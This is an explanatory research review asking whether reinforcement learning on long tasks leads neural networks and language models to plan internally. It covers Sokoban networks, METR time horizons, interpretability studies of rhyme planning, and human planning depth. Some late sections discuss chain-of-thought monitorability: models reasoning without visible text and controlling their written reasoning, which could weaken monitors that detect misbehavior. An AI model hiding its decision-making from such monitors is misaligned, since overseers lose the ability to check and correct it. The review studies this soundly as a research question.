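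In the puzzles the network failed, the right move was usually a sacrifice, which the network usually replaced with a quiet move. Sandmann and colleagues found that the last layers increasingly favor safe play. When they pushed the network's activity away from this preference, it solved 71.7 percent of the puzzles it had failed. Finding look-ahead in a network therefore doesn't show that the network will act on it, because learned preferences can outweigh it.

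### Is length the cause?

The networks with the clearest signs of planning did not learn from especially long tasks. A typical Sokoban solution takes 30 steps, while an Atari game can last thousands of steps and a Dota 2 game about 20,000. With the discount factor of 0.97 that Bush and colleagues used, Sokoban's final reward still keeps 40 percent of its value at the start of a 30-step solution.

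The chess network was trained on positions from games that an earlier version had played with tree search. It learned to predict which moves the search had favored and who had won. Because it didn't learn by trial and error, it never had to discover which moves led to a distant reward. Its look-ahead may have developed because that was a good way to predict the results of a search.

Sokoban also combines irreversible moves with many different boards, and either feature could favor planning. The DRC suits the game too, because its memory grid matches the board and a push affects only nearby squares.

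Comparisons between networks suggest that design affects whether a network learns to plan. Guez and colleagues also trained a recurrent network whose memory isn't arranged as a grid, using the same boards and rewards. Waiting didn't improve its performance, and even a larger version solved only 74 percent of new boards. Of the networks discussed here, this one comes closest to having trained on the task without learning to plan, although nobody in these studies looked inside it for plans.

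The waiting test can also miss planning. Bush and colleagues trained a network with 24 blocks of layers and no memory, so it can't carry a plan from one step to the next. They still found preliminary evidence that it builds a plan as information passes through its layers. They also studied a DRC with a single layer that runs nine times per move. It solved 84.9 percent of new boards, and waiting raised its success rate on medium-difficulty boards by only 0.8 percent. Yet they could read its plans, and changing those plans changed its actions.

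The variety of training boards also affects learning. When Guez and colleagues trained the DRC on only 10,000 boards, it did 6.5 percentage points worse on new boards than on those it had practiced. For a smaller version with one layer and one pass per move, the gap was 33.5 points. With 1,000 boards, the networks did worse even on the boards they had practiced, perhaps because there were too few easy ones to learn from first. The researchers didn't check whether the networks trained on fewer boards planned less, so the effect of variety on planning is unknown.

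In Sokoban, Taufeeque and colleagues found that boards the network could solve only after extra waiting tended to have longer solutions, but boards with longer solutions are usually harder in other ways too. To test length more directly, they built zigzag boards, where the route is long but straightforward, and changed the network's output stage so that it could handle larger boards. The network solved every zigzag up to 15×15 and failed at 16×16 and above, however long it waited. The extra length exceeded what the network's planning could handle rather than bringing out more planning. In 2025, Taufeeque and colleagues got the network to solve a 40×40 board by making the weights that extend routes 1.4 times as large, which helped it hold longer routes in memory.

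A longer game doesn't necessarily produce longer plans. Bush and colleagues trained a DRC on Mini PacMan, where an agent collects food while ghosts chase it. Each level can last 500 steps, and the agent can play several levels in one attempt. The researchers found little sign of a plan for the whole attempt, but they could partly read from the network which squares the agent would visit in the next 16 steps. They chose 16 after trying other options, so it isn't a measured limit on how far ahead the agent plans, and they describe the results as very preliminary. The plans may be short because the ghosts' movements make distant plans less useful and because mistakes are often easier to repair than in Sokoban.

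A cleaner test would make Sokoban longer without adding decisions. For example, the agent might have to choose the same direction three times in a row before it moves one square. The median solution would then take 90 steps instead of 30. Raising the discount factor from 0.97 to about 0.99 would keep the discounted value of the final reward the same. If length itself favors planning, networks trained on the slow version should rely more on internal plans. Researchers could then let the agent pull boxes, reduce the number of boards or use a network without a grid, one change at a time, to see which reduces planning the most.

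None of these studies ran such a comparison. Bush and colleagues call for more work on how a network's design and environment affect whether it learns to plan. They leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment.

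## Does training language models on long tasks favor planning inside the model?

The Sokoban networks started with random weights and learned only from Sokoban. A language model first learns to predict an enormous amount of human text, including plans, and it can write down plans of its own. Companies then train it with reinforcement learning on tasks that can take hours, often with a score only at the end.

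### How outcome training works

In outcome training, a language model attempts the same task many times. In each attempt it writes text, which can include calls to tools for actions such as opening a file or running a program, and reads what the tools return. At the end of each attempt, a checker scores the result. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes the simplest kind of score, which is 1 if the final answer is correct or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. According to Epoch AI, a research group, programming and mathematics suit this training because computers can easily verify the results.

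GRPO, the method that failed on Kobayashi and colleagues' sparse task, compares attempts at the same task with each other. An attempt with score r gets an *advantage* of

A = (r − average score of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight attempts pass, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each passing attempt has an advantage of 1.73 and each failing attempt has an advantage of −0.58. Every token the model wrote in an attempt gets that attempt's advantage. The update is the same as in REINFORCE, with the advantage in place of the return.

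Suppose that at some point in the task, the model either reads the error log or starts editing immediately, each with a probability of one half. Four attempts read the log, including both that pass, and the other four start editing. Because the two options are equally likely, each attempt that read the log adds half its advantage to the log odds of reading it, and each attempt that didn't subtracts half its advantage. The eight changes add up to 2.31, an average of 0.29 per attempt. With a step size of 1, the model's probability of reading the log rises from 50 to 57 percent.

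A habit that made no difference, such as adding a comment to the code, is reinforced just as much if it happens to occur in the same four attempts. These coincidences average out only over many groups. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group.

PPO can assign credit more finely by training a value network to predict the final score partway through an attempt and giving more credit to tokens that raise the prediction. Engineers can also assign credit by turn, where a turn is everything the model writes before it gets the next response from a tool. In each case, training makes successful actions more likely whether or not the model planned them.

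### How long is a long task?

The length of a language model's task depends on the unit used to measure it. A person might need two hours to fix a bug that a model fixes with 30 tool calls and 40,000 tokens. The nominal horizon is then 40,000 if each token counts as an action, and about 30 if each turn does. A model that reasons more before each call may use more tokens but fewer calls.

METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, measures a task's length by how many hours it takes skilled people. It then fits a curve to show how a model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The model's *50 percent time horizon* is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the time horizons of public models rose from about an hour in March 2025 to up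 to 27 hours by November 2026. They put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of about 4.3 months since 2023.

A 27-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, largely because they take fewer actions. They can often write code in one go that a person would write in stages. METR doesn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a thousand-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals new problems. The stages of such a task interact, which makes a purely reactive policy hard to find.

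The time a task takes humans is an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analyzed 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases. The human times are also uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, found that doubling times changed by less than 10 percent in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3, enough to turn a 27-hour horizon into 12 or 62 hours.

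Short tests can also predict results on much longer tasks. Brown, Du Toit and colleagues found in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* that a test of about ten steps correlated strongly with tests that take hundreds. A simple test of adaptability had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, in which models fix real software problems. This suggests that long tasks rely heavily on skills that short ones also use, but models that are better in general would score higher on both anyway.

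### How small errors add up

Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p and that any mistake ruins the task. It then completes t steps with probability pᵗ. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use this to calculate the longest task that the model can complete with probability s:

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

| Accuracy per step | Success over 100 steps | Success over 1,000 steps | Steps at 50% success |
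|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.003% | Almost 0% | 7 |
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% | 69 |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% | 693 |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% | 6,931 |

On these assumptions, a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes per hour of human work can complete tasks about ten times as long. A model could therefore go from one-hour to 27-hour tasks by making 1/27 as many mistakes per hour, without looking any further ahead.

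Sinha and colleagues gave models the plan so that they could study this kind of reliability separately from planning. The models saw a list of five-letter words, each paired with a number from −99 to 99. On every turn the researchers named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total. All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. But when the models had to answer without reasoning first, even the best one in this test, Qwen3-32B, fell below 50 percent accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, although the task required no more knowledge or planning from them.

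The models' accuracy on each step also fell as the task went on. When the researchers put wrong answers into a model's record of earlier turns, the model made more new mistakes, and using a larger model didn't solve the problem. Qwen3 models trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering were not affected, even when all the earlier answers were wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this training may make models aim for success rather than continue the pattern of the text. However, these models' written reasoning never referred back to the earlier answers, which may be enough to explain the result.

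The researchers also measured how many additions a model could do in a single turn with at least 80 percent accuracy. Without written reasoning, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could do no more than six. DeepSeek-R1, its reasoning version, did over 100, and GPT-5, a leading model in 2025, did 2,176. By the formula, GPT-5 made about one mistake in 9,750 steps. A person who took ten seconds per addition would need six hours to do as many as GPT-5, but METR wouldn't call this a long task, because several people could each add up part of the list.

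Real tasks fit the formula less well. METR found that GPT-5, which has a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on roughly a third of tasks that take people 90 minutes to 3 hours, and always failed on another third. METR runs each task six times, and if every run had an independent 50 percent chance of success, all six would have the same result on only about 3 percent of tasks. Many failures therefore seem to depend on what the task requires, not just on how many chances the model has to make a mistake.

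### Why long tasks might favor internal planning

Outcome training rewards a model's results without specifying how to reach them. If a model succeeds more often when it works out consequences internally, training strengthens that computation as well as the words the model produced. In the basic version of GRPO, a choice in the first minute gets as much credit for success as one made just before the end. MONA removes this link between early choices and later results.

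Foresight can matter more in a longer task if early choices are hard to undo. A poor way of organizing the data may never cause trouble in a small program, but in a large one every later feature has to fit it, and changing it can mean redoing most of the work. A model that predicts these problems before it starts will pass more often than one that discovers them after ten hours.

Long tasks also reward recovery from mistakes. Suppose a model makes a mistake in 1 percent of its steps, and any mistake it doesn't repair causes it to fail the task. If it notices and repairs nine out of ten mistakes, only 0.1 percent of its steps do lasting damage, and its chance of completing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 percent.

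But recovering from a mistake often takes no planning. A model can run its tests after every change and fix whatever fails. It needs foresight more when a mistake causes no visible problem for hours or can't be undone. Training on long tasks therefore favors planning most strongly when such mistakes are common, and a long task can have very few of them.

### Good habits and written plans

Pretraining gives a model good habits, which can shorten the effective horizon as they did for the combination lock. Suppose a task takes 100 turns and only one of ten actions is right on each turn. A pretrained model that chooses correctly 95 percent of the time succeeds about once in 170 attempts. If this model replaces random play, Laidlaw and colleagues' bound for goal-reaching tasks limits the effective horizon to about 4 instead of about 100. Outcome training then only has to make the model's existing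 reactions more reliable.

The benefit depends heavily on how good the habits are. At 90 percent accuracy, the model succeeds only once in about 38,000 attempts. In nearly every group of eight attempts, all eight then fail, and the model learns nothing from them. Pretraining may also have taught the model some internal planning, since predicting the next line of a proof or program can require anticipating what comes later. In that case, outcome training may simply use planning that the model already does.

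A model can also write its plan down. It can save a list of subtasks in a file and reread it a hundred tool calls later to choose an action that fits the current subtask. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably had a 50 percent horizon of 15 to 40 minutes when it had to answer without a written chain of thought. Ward, Gould and Woodruff, in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, find that such horizons have doubled about once a year, while METR's horizons, measured with models allowed to write and use tools, double every 3.6 months.

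The two kinds of horizon were measured on different tasks, so they are only roughly comparable. Still, the gap between minutes and hours suggests that models depend on written reasoning and tools for much of their success on long tasks. The horizon without written reasoning is also growing faster than expected. The researchers who tested Astra had earlier predicted that it could exceed 7 minutes by 2028. A model that writes out a plan may also still search internally, comparing several plans before it writes one down.

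### New abilities or better odds?

A pass or fail mark carries at most one bit of information, so outcome training might only make a model use its existing habits more often. Yue and colleagues tested this by giving models many attempts at each problem and measuring pass@k, the share of problems a model solves at least once in k attempts. A model that solves a problem 1 percent of the time has a 92 percent chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts.

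Models did better after reinforcement learning when they had one attempt per problem, but the original models overtook them when given many attempts. On Minerva, a set of mathematics problems, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. Lucky guesses don't seem to explain this. Yue and colleagues read the solutions to grade-school problems that each model rarely got right. The original model produced at least one valid solution for 24 of 25 such problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25.

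Six training algorithms gave similar results. Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, did extend the range of problems the model could solve.

*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) reports a similar result for short training of a small mathematics model. Of the 29 problems that the model got wrong before training and right afterward, the original model solved 23.5 percent on the first random attempt and all 29 within 64 attempts. Longer training modestly improved reasoning, in addition to a much larger improvement from better formatting. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond what its original version could do.

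On long tasks, it is harder to tell whether training has given a model a new ability or made it more reliable at what it could already do. Suppose training only strengthens existing habits, raising the model's accuracy from 90 to 99 percent per step. Over 100 steps, its success rate rises from one in 38,000 to more than one in three. The original model would have less than a 3 percent chance of succeeding even once in 1,024 attempts, so pass@k would almost always make the trained model appear to have a new ability.

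Yue and colleagues mainly tested models on single answers to mathematics, programming and image problems rather than on tasks that take hours and require tools. They suggest that training over many turns of interaction might produce abilities that the original model lacks. But their results don't show whether training increases internal planning. If the original model plans in some attempts and those attempts succeed more often, training can make planning more common without giving the model a new ability.

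### Learning to find routes

Wang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning*, studied a simpler case that they could analyze mathematically. A single-layer transformer had to write a route from a starting point to a destination on a map of 100 points joined by one-way links, with each point represented by a token. It first trained on ten randomly generated routes for each of about 20 percent of the possible pairs of start and destination. It then trained on the same pairs with reinforcement learning, receiving a reward of 1 for a valid route and 0 otherwise.

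Wang and colleagues prove that each basic policy-gradient update with this reward is the same as supervised training on the correct routes the model has just produced. (GRPO also makes the choices in failed attempts less likely.) Reinforcement learning helps here through exploration: the model finds correct routes that weren't in its examples and then learns from them. In their experiments, policy gradients improved accuracy on new pairs, while more supervised training on the old examples reduced it.

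Policy gradients also kept making the model's routes less varied, even after it got every training pair right, until it produced only one route per pair. Its accuracy on new pairs then began to fall. This may help explain why Yue and colleagues' trained models solved fewer problems than the base models when both had many attempts.

A common remedy is to penalize the model for moving too far from its original behavior. If the penalty has strength λ, Wang and colleagues show that the final probability of any next step the model still uses is proportional to

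q × exp(v/λ)

where q is the step's original probability and v is the chance that it belongs to a valid route. Suppose one step always works but has an original probability of 1 percent, and the only alternative never works. With λ = 0.1, the trained model takes the right step more than 99 percent of the time. With λ = 1, it does so only 2.7 percent of the time. The penalty preserves variety, but it can also prevent the model from learning good actions that it rarely took before.

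Wang and colleagues also tried Q-learning, which estimates the value of each next step. When they rewarded only complete valid routes, the estimates for different steps became identical and the model failed almost completely. The model succeeded when they rewarded it for reaching the destination and penalized it each time it used a link that didn't exist. It learned which points are linked and which points can lead to each destination, and it kept its routes varied.

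A model can find routes in this way without searching, by repeatedly choosing a point that is linked to its current position and can lead to the destination. The attention patterns in the trained networks suggest that they chose each step mainly from the current point and the destination, much as a lookup table would. A network with one layer has little capacity for search, and because the map never changed, it could store what it needed. A coding agent has many more layers and works on varied projects, so it has more capacity and more reason to search.

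## Is there evidence that such training deepens planning inside language models?

A coding agent's test score can't show whether the agent planned internally or relied on good habits and written notes. So researchers have examined activity inside language models, using much the same probes and interventions that others used on the Sokoban and chess networks. Many of these studies use rhyming verse, because a natural-sounding line has to lead up to its last word.

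Suppose a model writes a line that must rhyme with "grab it", and ends it with "rabbit". Three different findings might lead someone to say that it planned the rhyme:

- The rhyme is *decodable* if a classifier can predict "rabbit" from the model's activity before the model starts the line.
- The activity is *causal* if changing it changes the output, so that swapping the pattern for "rabbit" with the pattern for another word produces a line ending in that word.
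- The model *compares alternatives* if it represents several possible endings, works out what each would lead to, and chooses between them on that basis.

Internal search means comparing alternatives. A model could fix on "rabbit" by habit, without representing any other ending, and still pass the tests for decodable and causal information.

### Decoding a word and planning for it

Hanna and Ameisen (2026) show in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that being able to decode a model's future output is weak evidence that it plans. If a model always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, a classifier can predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task needs no planning.

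Causal information can also be insufficient to show planning. A model completing "The capital of Texas is Austin" may already represent "Austin" when it reads "Texas", and erasing that representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. But the model would probably write "is" next whatever the capital was, so "Austin" probably had no influence on the words leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen therefore set two conditions. In *forward planning*, a representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In *backward planning*, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier words that fit it.

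In a 2025 study, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They found a representation of "rabbit" at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second. When they changed this representation, the model wrote a different last word and also different words before it. They found a representation of "habit" at the same point, and when they suppressed "rabbit", the model ended the line with "habit" instead.

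Having two candidate rhymes active at once is closer to comparing alternatives than planning a single word is. However, the model may have used whichever rhyme was more strongly active, without working out what line each would produce. The plan also covered only one short line.

### Larger models plan more, but not far

Hanna and Ameisen looked for the same abilities in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. In their simplest test, the models completed sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". If the model is going to write "accountant", the right next word is "an", so the choice depends on a word it hasn't written yet.

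The two smallest models always wrote "a". The 4-billion-parameter and 8-billion-parameter models did better, and the 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80 percent of the cases that needed it. To see how, the researchers used transcoders, auxiliary networks that describe a layer's computation as a large set of features. Only a few features are active on any input, and each should ideally represent one concept. In the largest model, features for "accountant" activated other features that made "an" more likely.

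Erasing the features for the planned word made "an" less likely in cases the models had gotten right. Making those features five times as strong made "an" much more likely in cases the models had gotten wrong, while strengthening random features didn't help. The fivefold boost also worked in the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter models, so they seem to have an early form of the same mechanism. Neither change had much effect when the right word was "a", probably because the models write "a" by default.

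A less interesting explanation is that the pattern for "accountant" might resemble the pattern for "an" closely enough to favor it directly. Hanna and Ameisen tested this by strengthening the planning features while holding all the other features fixed, and the effect was much weaker. Another is that the model might treat "an accountant" as a single long word. But the larger models also wrote "is" correctly in sentences like "there is 1 dog left", where "is 1" is unlikely to be a unit. Smaller models could work out that one dog was left and still write "there are 1 dog", because they didn't use that information to choose the earlier word.

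In all these sentences, the planned word comes almost immediately. The researchers also gave the models 985 first lines of couplets on 43 topics. The larger models produced a rhyme more than half the time and often identified one in advance, but they seldom chose the earlier words of the line to fit it. When the researchers pushed the models toward particular words in ordinary prose, both forward and backward planning increased with model size, and forward planning developed faster.

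This is good evidence that larger models plan more over short distances. It doesn't show that they compare plans, and it comes from models of different sizes, not from one model trained with different amounts of reinforcement learning.

### Where a rhyme takes effect

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) most clearly shows the gap between information that can be decoded from a model's activity and information that affects its output. The paper tests three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3. Ma and Rui trained classifiers to predict a couplet's rhyming word from the model's activity at the line break, on average eight tokens before the model wrote the word. In general text, similar classifiers did no better at that distance than guessing from word frequencies. They did far better on couplets, at least in the largest model of each family.

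The signal could still be a by-product of reading the first rhyme word. To test this, Ma and Rui ran the model on a first line and replaced its activity at one position in one layer with activity from a line that had a different rhyme. Then they counted how often the model's second line rhymed with that other line.

In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the line break redirected the rhyme up to 63 percent of the time. That figure comes from five pairs of lines with 20 samples each, and the rates for individual pairs ranged from 40 to 90 percent. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, the same change had almost no effect in any layer, even though the rhyme could be decoded at the line break in all three models. Replacing the activity at the last word of the first line did redirect their rhymes, so these models seem to use that word directly when producing the rhyme. Size alone can't explain the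 difference, since the Llama model is the largest of the three.

Even Gemma's result may not show that the model chose a word in advance. Ma and Rui counted any word with the other rhyme as a success, so the line break could hold only the sound that the next line has to end with. The mechanism would fit that reading. Ma and Rui traced most of the effect to five attention heads, components that copy information from one position to another, and three of these attend almost entirely to the last word of the first line. Replacing the output of one, two or three heads did almost nothing, but replacing all five redirected the rhyme 46 percent of the time. A stricter test, which changed only the information that passed from the rhyme word through those heads, redirected it 57 percent of the time. Copying the required sound to the line break is useful preparation, but it does not involve choosing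 between possible lines.

### Keeping alternatives without comparing them

Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, looked for alternatives more directly. They avoided the usual classifiers because a classifier can learn to do part of the work itself. Instead, they trained a network to compress blocks of a language model's activity into a limited set of codes. They then measured the mutual information between the code A for one block and the code B for another:

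I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) log₂[ p(a,b) / (p(a)p(b)) ]

Mutual information is the number of bits that knowing one code reveals about the other. Suppose each block has two equally common codes. The mutual information is 1 bit if the codes always match, 0.53 bits if they match 90 percent of the time, and 0 if they match half the time. When activity before the answer shares information with activity much later in the answer, the early computation may be preparation for what comes later.

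The researchers applied this to an artificial grammar, a route-finding task and ordinary text. The shared information was concentrated near the next token when that token depended mainly on local grammar, and extended further ahead when the task required a longer view. The models also kept information about correct continuations they didn't write, and how much they kept varied with the difficulty of the task and the quality of the model.

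A model must represent an alternative to compare it with others, but predicting text can also require representing it. If two routes on a map are equally common in training, a well-trained model should give the first step of each a probability of about one half. Its activity then has to contain information about both routes. A random draw can settle which one it writes, even if the model never computes where either leads. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution that mutual information isn't a direct measure of planning. They use it only to compare cases within the same setting, and it describes averages over many inputs rather than what happens on any one of them.

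Their study also compared models trained to predict only the next token with models trained to predict several tokens at once. Predicting several tokens made the models modestly less short-sighted. This suggests that a training objective can lengthen the planning horizon somewhat if it explicitly requires information about later tokens, which outcome training does not.

### How much is settled before the reasoning starts?

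Models trained by outcome reward usually write out their reasoning, and they might already contain a plan for the whole solution when they begin. Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?* on 12 tasks, ranging from commonsense questions to competition mathematics. They trained small add-on networks to predict the final answer from the model's activity at each point in its written reasoning.

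One of the tasks, Parity, asks whether a certain digit appears an even or odd number of times in a sequence. The model writes out its count digit by digit. Before the model reached the last digit, Xu and colleagues could predict its answer only about half the time, no better than chance. Afterward, their accuracy rose above 90 percent. In another task, the model had to decide whether two points lie on the same loop of links, and its answer became predictable only once it had written out a complete path or loop. On simpler questions, the researchers did find early hints of the answer, which they attribute to rough pattern matching rather than a precise plan.

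These findings come partly from a model that had received outcome training on the tasks themselves. Xu and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which has no built-in reasoning mode. It then beat the larger Qwen3 models on Parity, the loop task and a third task that requires many explicit steps, and its reasoning ran to roughly 1,000 characters instead of more than 10,000. The researchers expected the trained model to show about as much internal planning as these tasks allow, but its answer to Parity still wasn't predictable until the end.

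A model may still have a plan when its answer is unpredictable. A person can plan how to count the coins in a jar without knowing the total. The prompt contains the whole sequence of digits, so the model could in principle work out the answer before writing anything, but transformers are known to struggle with this task without intermediate steps. The late answer therefore shows that the model uses its written steps to do the computation. It is weaker evidence about whether the model had already chosen a method, or had weighed that method against another.

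The model could write down as many steps as it needed, so GRPO also gave it little incentive to do the counting internally. Xu and colleagues report the trained model's horizon without a matching measurement from before GRPO, so these results can't show whether training lengthened it.

### What changes with reinforcement learning

Yue and colleagues compared the problems that models solved before and after reinforcement learning, but did not compare the models' internal activity. *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (Wang, Low and colleagues, 2026), a study from OpenAI, offers a more relevant comparison. It examines how pretraining, architecture, reinforcement learning and model-generated data affect a model's ability to solve problems without written reasoning and its ability to control what its written reasoning contains when asked.

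They measured the quality of pretraining by perplexity, which for N tokens is

exp( −(1/N) Σ ln pᵢ )

where pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the i-th token of a real text before seeing it. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. Lower perplexity means better prediction.

Wang, Low and colleagues found that the ability to reason without writing closely tracks improvements in pretraining, and that some changes in architecture also improved it. Reinforcement learning and model-generated data could increase models' control over their written reasoning. This is evidence that outcome training is not the main cause of unwritten reasoning. That is plausible because a model that can write intermediate steps can earn more reward by writing better ones, so it gains less from learning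 to do without them.

The forum post *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) collects other results consistent with this, in which a base model's perplexity correlates strongly with how well its later versions perform without written reasoning. Companies have also been increasing reinforcement learning over the same years, so a correlation across released models can't fully separate its effect from that of better base models. The post adds that architecture may contribute, citing a report that GPT-6 Astra is a looped transformer, which passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. The Sokoban network also reused its layers, and the extra passes let it improve its plans. Looping might help a language model plan in a similar way, but none of these studies has shown that it does.

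OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (December 2025) studied how reinforcement learning affects a monitor's ability to detect misbehavior from a model's written reasoning. At the scale of the leading models of the time, more reinforcement learning did not meaningfully reduce that ability. If training had been moving much of the models' decision-making out of the text, monitors would probably have done worse. But monitors look for signs of misbehavior, and a model could do more internal planning while still writing down enough for them to detect the misbehavior.

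The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. This requires internal computation, but not necessarily search. For example, adding six numbers without writing anything down takes several steps, but the model doesn't have to choose between courses of action. More unwritten reasoning therefore makes internal search more feasible, but doesn't show that it happens.

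### The comparison that is missing

None of the studies described here tests the same language model before and after outcome training to measure whether it compares alternatives internally, and none varies the length of the training tasks to see whether internal planning changes. Hanna and Ameisen tested both base models and the finished Qwen-3 models, but the training between the two includes more than reinforcement learning, so any difference couldn't be attributed to outcome reward.

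Xu and colleagues have released their code, data and models, so a first test would take little effort. Researchers could give the original Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and the GRPO-trained version the same written solutions, and test how early the answer can be decoded from each model's activity. Using the same text matters because the trained model writes in a different style, which could by itself change the result. The test would show whether outcome training lengthened the planning horizon on those tasks, though only in the sense of how early the answer can be decoded.

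To test for search, researchers would need a task with a real choice. Suppose a model starts a simulated software project by choosing one of two ways to store the data, and several facts in the project description together imply that one of them will fail later. The researchers could train four copies of the same model, rewarding only the final result. The flawed method would fail after 5 turns for two copies and after 50 for the other two. In each pair, one copy could switch storage methods later, and the other would have to keep its first choice. The additional turns would be routine, so that the longer task didn't require more knowledge or decisions.

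The copies would also need similar pass rates. Small errors add up over more turns, so the copies would otherwise learn from different numbers of successful attempts. The researchers could avoid this by having the simulator carry out the routine turns. A fifth copy could learn from written examples of successful projects, with the same number of updates, to separate the effect of outcome reward from that of more practice with such projects.

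The test projects would combine facts in ways that no copy had seen in training, and the models would have to make the first choice without writing anything. Researchers would look for representations of both storage methods and of what each leads to. They would then change only the part of the model's activity that represents one method's predicted result, for example from failure to success. If the model's choice switched, and switched back when they made the other method look better still, that would be good evidence that the model compares alternatives. If it responded only to particular words in the project description, a learned reaction would be the better explanation.

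If project length itself deepens internal planning, the two copies trained on 50-turn projects should respond more strongly to these changes than the two trained on 5-turn projects. If being unable to undo mistakes deepens it instead, the copies that had to keep their first choice should respond more strongly at both lengths. Outcome training might also improve only the plans that models write down. In that case, all four copies would choose better than the original model when they could write first, but the internal tests would give the same results as before training.

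## How do people carry out long projects without planning them all in their heads?

People complete projects that take months or years, yet experiments suggest they look only a few moves ahead in their heads. They compensate with habits, notes, instruments, other people's work and frequent corrections.

### How far ahead people look

In *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay*, van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues (2023) measured planning with a board game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a four-by-nine board, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 1.2 × 10¹⁶ unfinished positions, far too many to memorize. The researchers fitted a search program to each person's moves. The program scores positions by their patterns of pieces, follows the most promising line of play, drops weak lines and sometimes overlooks a pattern. It correctly predicted 41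 percent of the moves not used to fit it, and the squares it examined were similar to the ones people looked at.

The program matched people best when it planned 4 to 6 moves ahead. That count includes the opponent's moves, so only two or three are the player's own. Practice increased the depth by only about one move in thirty people who played over five sessions, and by slightly less in 1,000 users of a phone app over 100 games. In the five-session experiment, players' ratings rose by 90 points, and the researchers attribute 36 of these to deeper planning and 46 to fewer oversights.

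Even an estimated planning depth of 4 to 6 moves may be too high. Van Opheusden and colleagues explain that the program plans only the first few moves concretely and often keeps searching after its choice is settled. A version that stops earlier gives lower estimates, but they still increase with practice.

*Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) places the study in a long debate about whether experts mainly recognize patterns or search ahead. Recognizing patterns may help players search by letting them evaluate more positions in the same time. Better players were also better at reconstructing the important patterns from memory.

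People also plan without considering every possible sequence of actions. In *Bonsai Trees in Your Head* (Huys, Eshel and colleagues, 2012), 46 volunteers moved between six boxes on a screen by pressing one of two buttons. Each move won or lost points, and the volunteers had to plan 2 to 8 moves, which gave them 4 to 256 possible sequences. They tended to stop considering a sequence as soon as it reached a large loss. In a three-move task, ruling out one of the two opening moves this way leaves only four of the eight sequences to consider.

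But cutting off the search at a large loss could also lose the volunteers points. In one group the large loss was 140, and there was always an equally good route that avoided it. In another it was only 70, and accepting it was often the best way to reach a gain of 140. The volunteers cut off their search about as readily in both groups. They could accept the loss of 70 to reach the gain in three-move tasks, but tended to avoid it when the same three moves came at the end of a five-move task.

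Past rewards also influenced the volunteers. One move lost 20 points but made it possible to win 140 on the next move, and they chose it 90 percent of the time when they had moves left. They still chose it about 40 percent of the time on the last move, when it was a mistake because the other button won 20 points.

### Short plans with large steps

A five-step plan can cover a long time if the steps are large. *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost*, a study of how people set subgoals, gives the example of cooking dinner, which people might divide into choosing a recipe, buying the ingredients and preparing the food. If each step of a five-step plan has its own five-step plan, and so on for five levels, the result is 5⁵ = 3,125 small steps. At an hour each, these would take about a year and a half of full-time work, but no single plan has more than five steps.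 This is the human counterpart of temporal abstraction, and it also depends on the steps fitting together.

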